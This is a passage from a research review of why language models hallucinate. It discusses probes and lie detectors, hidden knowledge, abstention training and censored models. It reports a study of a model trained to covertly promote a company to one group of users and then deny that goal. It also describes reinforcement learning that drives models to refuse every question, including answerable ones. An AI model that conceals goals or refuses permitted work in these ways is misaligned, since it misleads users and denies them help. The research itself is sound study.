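Another check uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) divides such statements into those about well-known fictional characters and things and those about newly invented things, which should not appear in any model's training data. If a probe for falsity classifies the statements about invented things as false but not the ones about well-known fiction, it is probably responding to familiarity.

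The probe would also have to distinguish lies from honest answers with the same wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows it. The team built several detectors by comparing models' activations when they played honest and deceptive characters. On Llama 3.3 70B, one detector flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, because it had mainly picked up the words of a denial.

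They then built a detector from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denials after every question, so that only the questions differed. Among identically worded replies, the resulting "knowledge direction" separated 78 lies from 112 honest denials with an AUROC of 0.79. Almost all of 1,000 random directions scored below 0.73. The detector also worked on Mistral and, by a small margin, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials came from different questions, so topic differences may explain part of the result.

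The knowledge direction can identify a false "I don't know" because claiming ignorance is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Hallucination is nearly the reverse, since the model answers when it may not know, and a sign of knowledge is then not evidence of a lie. In a competition for lie detectors, the direction had an AUROC of only 0.24 on a model trained to fabricate references, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

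Personas complicate the test further. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the prompt described the user as a business customer, and to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The model told both groups that it had no such goal. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. They suggest that the persona for free customers may in some sense "believe" the denial. A model could likewise represent a date as false in one setting but not in another, so researchers would have to run the probe on the conversation where the hallucination occurs.

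Finally, the signal should affect the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along a direction that detected truth in every type of statement they tested, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly. Steering along directions specific to one type of statement strengthened that preference. A probe can evidently detect information that has little effect on the answer. If a model represents an invented date as false, weakening that representation should change how likely the model is to give the date.

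Even a good probe might find no representation of falsehood, because the model may not have one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a hypothetical model that is an enormous table of stored replies. It could produce every lie and every honest answer that a normal model gives, with no internal state that all the lies share. Real language models are not tables, but one that has learned to follow a request for a birthday with a date may be a little like this when it has no information about the person. It could give a date without representing it as true or false.

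## Do models hold the right answer, or a doubt, that they leave unsaid?

A model can fall short of honesty even if it doesn't internally represent its answer as false. Unlike a stopped clock, it might store the right answer and give a different one, or register that its grounds are weak and answer as if they were strong.

### A grid of knowledge and certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the right answer stored in its parameters and how certain it is of the wrong answer it gives. The table lists the paper's names for the four combinations.

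| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here comes from the model's probabilities, not its wording, so some of the cell names are confusing. A model in the "informed hedging" cell may state its false answer without any hedge, as Dev did. The "uninformed guess" cell can include a model that learned a false fact from its training text, which is Ben's mistake and not really a guess.

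To find out what a model knows, the team put questions from two standard datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question six times, once by taking the most likely token at each step and five times with some randomness. The team counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if none were. By this test, the models knew about two thirds of the answers on TriviaQA and about a third on Natural Questions. The team set aside the questions that fell in between, which made up fewer than 6%.

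The team then tried to make the models fail on facts they knew by putting new introductions before the questions. Some were requests for truthful and accurate answers, and others were written in the voice of a nervous user or as an ordinary request for help. One, full of spelling mistakes, described a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

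The errors under the Bob prompt are weak evidence that a model withholds what it knows, because the prompt encourages it to play a poor student. But errors were nearly as common when the introduction asked for the truth. Some of the errors may have occurred because the new prompts showed the model only one worked example, while the knowledge test showed it three before each question.

Next, the team used steering to check that they had sorted the errors correctly. They averaged the activations behind wrong answers and those behind right answers, then shifted 48 attention heads in the direction from the wrong average to the right one. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on known facts and under 8% of those on unknown facts, leaving most of both in place. Some of the gap between known and unknown facts is unsurprising,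 since the models had answered the known questions correctly six times under another prompt, so a small change in processing might easily bring the right answer back.

The team measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the cutoff. These confident errors tended to recur when the prompt changed, so they were not just noise. On Natural Questions, the confident errors that Mistral made under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

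The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different things.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 4–14% | Questions on known facts, which the model got wrong after the prompt changed |
| 9–43% | Errors on known facts, which the model made with high certainty |
| Up to 22% | Errors on known facts in the steering test, which steering corrected |
| Under 8% | Errors on unknown facts in the steering test, which steering corrected |

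Under the realistic prompts, Llama would get about 3.4% of all TriviaQA questions wrong despite knowing the answer, and about 31% wrong without knowing it. Across the three models and both collections, known facts would account for roughly 4% to 10% of errors, assuming that the models continue to fail the questions they failed six times. On these figures, ignorance is still by far the most common cause of error. However, Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may store a fact but consistently fail to produce it, and their test would count that fact as unknown.

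### Answers that a model stores but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts of this kind, which they call hidden knowledge. They define knowledge by ranking. Take a question and a list of possible answers, some right and some wrong, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that scoring method, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

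External scoring methods use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would write the answer or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use the model's activations, as the team's probe did. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six possible answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three pairs in the correct order. Asking the model about each answer got five right, and the probe got all eight.

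The team tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best external method, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe that only recognised familiar subjects could not have done this, since all the answers it ranked were about the same subject. But the stored information was hard to use. When the team chose the probe's top-ranked answer from 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. It would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among those attempts.

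These models were small, but larger ones also store facts that they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text of an article up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the missing name or date. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. For example, if an article said that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question would be which band played its first gig there.

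The leading models stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly most of the time. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones, but it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

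When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Like people, the models could also recognise answers that they could not produce. Reverse questions were no harder for them than direct ones when they could choose from a list.

Missing information therefore explains fewer of these models' errors than one might expect, at least on facts that appear in Wikipedia. But if someone has never published their birthday, it may not be stored in any model.

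### Is a failure of recall dishonest?

Simhi and colleagues study "dishonest" hallucinations, which they define as answers that don't match the model's internal knowledge. They take the word from *Truthful AI* but replace belief with stored knowledge in the definition. The change matters because honest people often fail to say what they know.

A teacher might call a girl by her older sister's name even though she knows the girl's name and would get it right six times out of six in a quiet moment. Her words don't match what she knows, but she isn't hiding anything. The model's switch from polar bear to Arctic fox looks much like this.

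There is a case for the stricter label. If a model gives the same right answer six times, that is about as strong as behavioural evidence of belief gets. When it then says something else, it asserts what it does not believe, which breaks the belief norm. But the teacher breaks the same norm. If we excuse her because the name she meant to say did not come to her, we should excuse the model too, unless something other than a lapse explains its answer. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the explanation was training for approval.

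Gekhman and colleagues, like Calderon and colleagues, compare their findings to a word on the tip of the tongue. The comparison fits when the right answer does not appear in 1,000 attempts, which looks like inability. A system hiding the answer would also never produce it, but nothing gave Gemma a reason to hide which company makes a bus.

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can usually tell that they haven't found it, so an honest speaker says "I know this, give me a moment" rather than offering another word as if it were the right one. Whether a recall failure involves dishonesty therefore depends less on whether the answer is stored than on whether the speaker can tell that something is missing.

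This reverses the ranking that the grid suggests. Simhi and colleagues are most concerned about confident errors on known facts, and that may be the right priority for safety, because methods that look for low certainty tend to miss these errors. But a model that is certain of its wrong answer has no doubt to report, so it resembles the teacher. A model in the "hesitation" cell also has the correct answer stored, but its certainty is low. If it states a wrong answer flatly, it is guessing without saying so, and the honesty view has a better case against it.

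### How a familiar name can switch off doubt

Whether a model has a doubt to report depends partly on its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They broke down the model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a type of request. They then traced how the features influence one another in an approximate copy of the model, and tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original.

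They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. These features push the model towards apologizing and refusing, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. If a question is about someone the model has plenty of information about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the refusal and the model answers.

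When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognise the name and said it could find no definite record of him. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. Without the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model said Batkin plays pickleball.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and the model refused to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls such cases misfires, in which the model recognises a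 name but has no other information about the person. Karpathy is a milder case, since the model connected him with the right field.

The default refusal is active for every question, so it is not a doubt about Karpathy's papers that the model left unsaid. His name had partly switched the refusal off by the time the model answered. In effect, the model mistook recognising a name for knowing the answer. This failure of self-assessment fits the capability view better than the honesty view. It may also help explain the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers but whose birthday presumably appears almost nowhere. However, the study does not show that DeepSeek-V3 has a circuit of this kind.

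The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so they conclude that they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Earlier work still supports the general idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' activations that indicate whether a model recognises the subject of a question, and evidence that these directions affect whether it will answer.

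In some models, the unfamiliarity of a name has almost no effect on the answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that Bielik, a family of Polish language models, wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes and almost never refused, even at 11 billion weights. Yet a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the models' activations that the names were unfamiliar, and this signal was already close to its maximum in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

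Bielik comes closer than Claude to having an unspoken doubt, because nothing had switched the signal off. But the signal gave similar scores to invented athletes and to real but obscure ones, so it indicates that a name is unfamiliar, not that the person doesn't exist or the biography is false. If the signal also doesn't influence whether the model answers, calling it the model's doubt may be an overstatement.

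### The choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer more directly. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The team listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

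margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention

A model favours answering when the margin is zero or more, and abstaining when it is negative. The small model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

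The team tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions, each a mix of answerable and unanswerable ones. In the first set, the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer. In the second, they came with a passage that did not contain the answer. In the third, they needed several documents, one of which was missing.

Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. The margin separated the two with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across individual models and question sets. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models also made the opposite mistake, declining about 32% of the answerable questions.

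Each component of a model adds something to the final logits. To find out where the decision comes from, the team attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer, the two main types of component, and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates to open, and separately to close, and counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted. In the median model, the circuit contained 5.2% of the components.

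The components that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favor of answering rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. After that, it turned sharply negative when the model abstained. When the model answered, the late correction was too weak to cancel the earlier rise. When the team amplified the components that promote answering tenfold, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. But with the abstention components amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable ones.

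Switching off the components that promote answering mostly made models abstain less, when it should have made them abstain more. It also reduced the mean AUROC by 0.17. These components seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable, as well as promoting answering.

Nguyen and colleagues call the wrongly answered questions "unsupported commitment" and describe the problem as a failure of control, not knowledge. On their account, the model has a signal that it should abstain but fails to act on it. But an AUROC of 0.811 doesn't establish this for any particular question, and the signal itself may have been mistaken on most of the questions that the models wrongly answered.

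To improve on the models' decisions, the team trained a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's components. It decided correctly in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin alone. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to about 13%. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the published averages imply, the share of unanswerable questions that it let through fell only from about 30% to 25%. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more wrongful abstentions. The circuit therefore contained information that the models had not used, but at the chosen threshold this information mostly helped to prevent wrongful abstentions.

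The results also have limited bearing on an invented birthday. The models were small, although the classifier also improved decisions in two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion weights. More importantly, an unanswerable question is different from one whose answer a model hasn't learned. It is clear from the wording of "Who will win the World Cup in 2090?" that nobody can answer it, and a model can search a passage and find that it doesn't contain the answer. But the wording of "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is the same whether or not a model has learned the date, so the only sign of ignorance is the state of the model's own memory. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their findings apply more naturally to cases like OpenAI's missing charts, where the information is missing from the conversation.

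### Whether a model can use or report its doubt

Even if researchers can decode doubt from a model's activations, the model may be unable to mention it. A sweat sensor may detect nervousness that a person is unaware of, and it would be unfair to call that person dishonest for not admitting it. Supporting the honesty view therefore requires evidence that doubt can influence what a model does.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded how confident each model was in its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain.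 Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or subject matter.

The team also steered Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. But they had found the steering direction by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it preferred it only slightly. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, which would make the result less direct evidence that confidence controls abstention. The confidence that GPT-4o showed before it had any option to abstain is cleaner evidence, though only correlational.

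Even a model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer may use it badly. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated its right and wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.90, although some wrong options were absurd, which made this easier. When it could abstain, its right answers fell from 63.7% of questions to 30.0%, and its wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. Abstaining therefore removed about 53% of its right answers and about 63% of its wrong ones. As a yes-or-no signal of whether an answer was right, the decision to abstain had an AUROC of only about 0.55. The comparison is rough, because the model sometimes changed its choice between rounds and the second prompt wrongly said that some questions might have no correct option. But the gap is large, and it suggests that much of the information in a model's probabilities does not affect its decision to abstain.

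Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose a description of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These reports helped to predict when the models would abstain, even after allowing for the models' token probabilities, but they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The team also found information about confidence in the models' activations that neither the reports nor the probabilities fully captured.

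These models registered doubt and could act on it when the prompt offered a way to abstain. When such a model states a weak answer flatly in ordinary conversation, that is harder to excuse than the same behavior in Bielik, whose signal of unfamiliarity seems to affect almost nothing. But the ability to abstain can depend on small details of the prompt. Gemma 3 27B was told to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, but it did so on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and at a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made the model abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

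## What training changes, and what that shows about the cause

Telling a model in the prompt that it may abstain can make it do so when it is uncertain, but small changes in wording can undo the effect. Training gives stronger evidence about the cause of hallucination because it changes what a model does by default. Researchers can see which errors disappear after training and how many correct answers are lost as well.

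### What each view predicts

If models hallucinate because they lack knowledge, more training data and access to a search engine should turn wrong answers into right ones. Training them to abstain should make them withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones, because a model that can't distinguish the two can't withhold only its errors.

If models have internal signals of doubt but don't express them, rewarding them for expressing doubt should remove many errors and few right answers. If they encode the right answer but suppress it, honesty training should replace wrong answers with right ones, even when it teaches the models no new facts.

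The other views predict less. If models are indifferent to truth, penalizing errors might reduce that indifference, but the result would look much like a model learning to express its uncertainty. The view that models assert nothing makes no prediction about error rates.

We can compare abstention training with abstaining at random to judge whether it removes wrong answers without losing too many right ones. A model that abstains on a random half of its questions loses half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, while a model that could identify its own errors perfectly would lose only the wrong ones.

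### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. They varied the reward for abstaining, r, from −0.5 to 0.3 across training runs.

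As with a penalty for wrong answers on a test, these rewards make answering better on average than abstaining only when confidence is above a threshold, here (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold, along with the results as percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained |
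|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 67.5 | 32.5 | – | 46.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Untrained, with the option | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a blind guess among four options did as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more when the reward was higher. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's errors fell from 32.5% of questions to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

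Qwen's wrong answers therefore fell by about 68% and its right answers by 29%. This is clearly better than abstaining at random, so the model already had some signal of which answers were likely to be wrong and wasn't using it. But if training didn't otherwise change its answers, the result corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.70, at the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues report for existing models. On a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the trained model would score 38, the same as the untrained model when given the option to abstain. Training made Qwen abstain more often without making it noticeably better at identifying its errors.

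The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The fall in Qwen's errors is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be.

Even without abstention training, larger models can withhold wrong answers while losing fewer right ones. When Kalai and colleagues discarded inconsistent answers from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, they removed about two thirds of the errors and only a seventh of the right answers. Abstention training should therefore have to outperform such a simple filter before we credit it with improving a model's self-knowledge.

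*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. It compares several forms of reinforcement learning with a separately trained answer selector, and tests whether training improves on a calibrated confidence filter. It also tests the models at two confidence thresholds not used in training and on two separate collections of trivia questions. The paper distinguishes better answer selection from evidence that a model abstains reliably across datasets.

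A filter can use only the uncertainty already represented in the model. If training does no better than the filter, it has at most taught the model to act on that uncertainty, as the honesty view predicts. If training does better, the model may have become better at recognising what it doesn't know, which is a gain in capability.

### How models learn to refuse too much

When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which was probably too cautious even for maximizing its own reward. In the run where abstaining earned 0, it answered about 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answering such questions would have earned an average of 0.43 points, more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

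*KARL* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the training algorithm, GRPO, which Jha and colleagues also used. GRPO has the model respond to the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The model then becomes more likely to produce responses that score above average.

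Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, answering wrongly seven times and abstaining once. If a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention is 0.875 above average, and dividing that by the standard deviation gives it a score of about 2.6. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead, it would be only 0.0875 above average, but the standard deviation would be ten times smaller, so the score would still be about 2.6.

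When a group contains only errors and abstentions, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for an error pushes the model towards abstaining equally hard, however small the difference. *KARL* reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining. Early in training, some of these groups will concern questions the model could have learned to answer. Once the model abstains in all eight responses, every reward is the same and the algorithm has nothing to learn from, which may explain why the paper describes the collapse as irreversible.

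Rewards that count only right answers have the opposite effect. *KARL* found that under such rewards, abstention fell to zero early in training while accuracy kept rising. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, at least when developers use the grades as rewards.

Developers can try to prevent needless refusals by penalising a model for refusing answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested this with a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without the penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy, but the model then refused fewer unanswerable questions.

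Another approach is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the basic reward at 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly, and adjusts it if the model starts refusing too often or too rarely. In *TIAR* (2026), the user chooses a risk level t, and the reward is 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's confidence is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a single fixed reward gives only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered.

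It is also hard to use reinforcement learning to teach abstention to a model that almost never abstains, because the training can reward only what the model already does sometimes. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of a set of mathematics problems. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, although its correct answers rose from about 50% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then showed Granite examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". The model then got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. In another version, they used "I don't know" only for problems that the model had got wrong. This time it got only 21% right and 34% wrong, although these examples should have taught it more about its limits. Compared with the original model, it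 lost a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, so it did worse than if it had abstained at random.

Jha and colleagues attribute the poor result to the number of abstentions in the examples, which left the model answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began. Training may also have made it worse at mathematics. Whatever the cause, a model can learn to say "I don't know" often without learning to recognize which questions it can't answer.

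### Matching words to doubt

Abstention training teaches a model either to answer or to decline. Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, faithful uncertainty, which allows a low-confidence answer as long as its wording shows how low the confidence is.

They define a model's internal doubt by how likely it is to contradict its answer if asked again. Researchers can therefore repeat a question, count how many of the answers agree in meaning, and compare the result with the confidence expressed in the wording. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 expressed far more confidence than its behaviour warranted when it gave the three birthdays.

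Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It is 95% confident in 100 of them and 55% confident in the other 100, and both figures are accurate. On average, it makes 5 errors in the confident group and 45 in the uncertain group.

If the model adds "I am 75% sure" to everything, the warning is correct on average, because 150 of the 200 answers are right. But it misstates the model's confidence in every answer by 20 percentage points, so blanket hedging is neither honest nor helpful. A user who checks 100 answers at random will find about 25 of the errors.

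If the model abstains on the uncertain group, it avoids 45 errors but withholds 55 right answers. With faithful wording, it gives all 200 answers and hedges the uncertain ones. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find 45 of the 50 errors and still have the 55 right answers.

The other 5 errors remain because the model's stated confidence in them matches its actual confidence, so only more knowledge can remove them. Training a model to refuse has the same limit. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, it was much less effective on errors that came from learned associations.

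A model can persist in these confident errors even after the user corrects it. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes a user who correctly remembered an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user they were wrong, attributed the story to a different character and invented a girlfriend called Gwen. If the model would give the same account every time, its confident tone accurately reflects its internal state, even if it annoys the user.

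Yona and colleagues argue that faithful wording is achievable because it only has to match the model's own confidence, not the world. But fixed training examples make this harder, because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows at that moment. If an example pairs "I don't know" with a fact the model does know, it teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have.

A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its wording would then seem to match its confidence in many tests without depending on it. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, and check whether the wording changes too.

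Other work that Yona and colleagues review suggests that training may be part of the reason models fail to express doubt. Models' confidence seems to be well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. Models designed to reason before answering express their confidence better than others, even though they sometimes hallucinate more. If models can get better at expressing doubt while their knowledge gets worse, or the reverse, a lack of knowledge can't explain why they don't express doubt. But Yona and colleagues also argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, as the capability view predicts.

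Search tools don't solve the problem. A model that can search no longer has to store every fact, but it still has to decide when to search and whether to rely on the results. Yona and colleagues warn that a low error rate may reflect a good search engine rather than the model's ability to recognize its limits, in which case the weakness would appear when the search fails. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* was designed for models that can search, which suggests that tools alone had not stopped them from guessing.

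### When the model does know

The suppression hypothesis is easiest to test when researchers have good evidence that the model knows the answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose training discourages accurate answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer accurately, so they evidently have at least some of the information.

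The team had GPT-5.2 generate questions on 12 such subjects, then chose 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately as the test set. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to these subjects. In some examples, the assistant replied honestly despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted that it had deceived the user earlier in the conversation.

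Each model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty fine-tuning raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and replies, also made the models more truthful, though less so than fine-tuning on the honesty examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training of almost any kind may weaken the censorship. But this can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the same Alpaca instructions with replies written by DeepSeek made the models' answers less honest.

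The models could also detect many of their own falsehoods. When asked to assess one of its own answers as though another model had written it, a censored model did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. A typical invented birthday is very different, because a model may have no way to check it.

When training releases suppressed knowledge, as in these results, right answers increase sharply even though the training supplied no relevant facts. Abstention training on the medical questions instead reduced Qwen's right answers. The two kinds of training have different aims, so a fair comparison would apply the same honesty fine-tuning to questions about obscure birthdays. If the model had been suppressing the correct dates, it should start giving them. If it hedged or abstained more instead, that would support the honesty view, and if nothing changed, the capability view would look stronger.

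No method removed all the falsehoods, even from the censored models. Some of those that remained may be ordinary hallucinations about facts the models never learned, and some may be censorship that the training didn't remove.

### Error rates in late 2026

The best current models make far fewer errors than earlier ones on some tests, but they differ in how they balance knowledge and caution. On the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also many more wrong ones. Claude scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, which suits a user who wants an answer only when the model is at least 75% confident, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 44.

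In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) examined how such problems have changed over time by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect to estimate how much of it remained in September 2026, and classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger.

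Recent language models invent references far less often than ChatGPT did in 2023. That year, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, although some still did. In the commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as at or close to zero.

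Other kinds of hallucination have been more persistent. Queen and Zou found that errors in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had lessened but not disappeared. The capability view explains the niche errors well, since a model has less to learn from when few people write about a subject.

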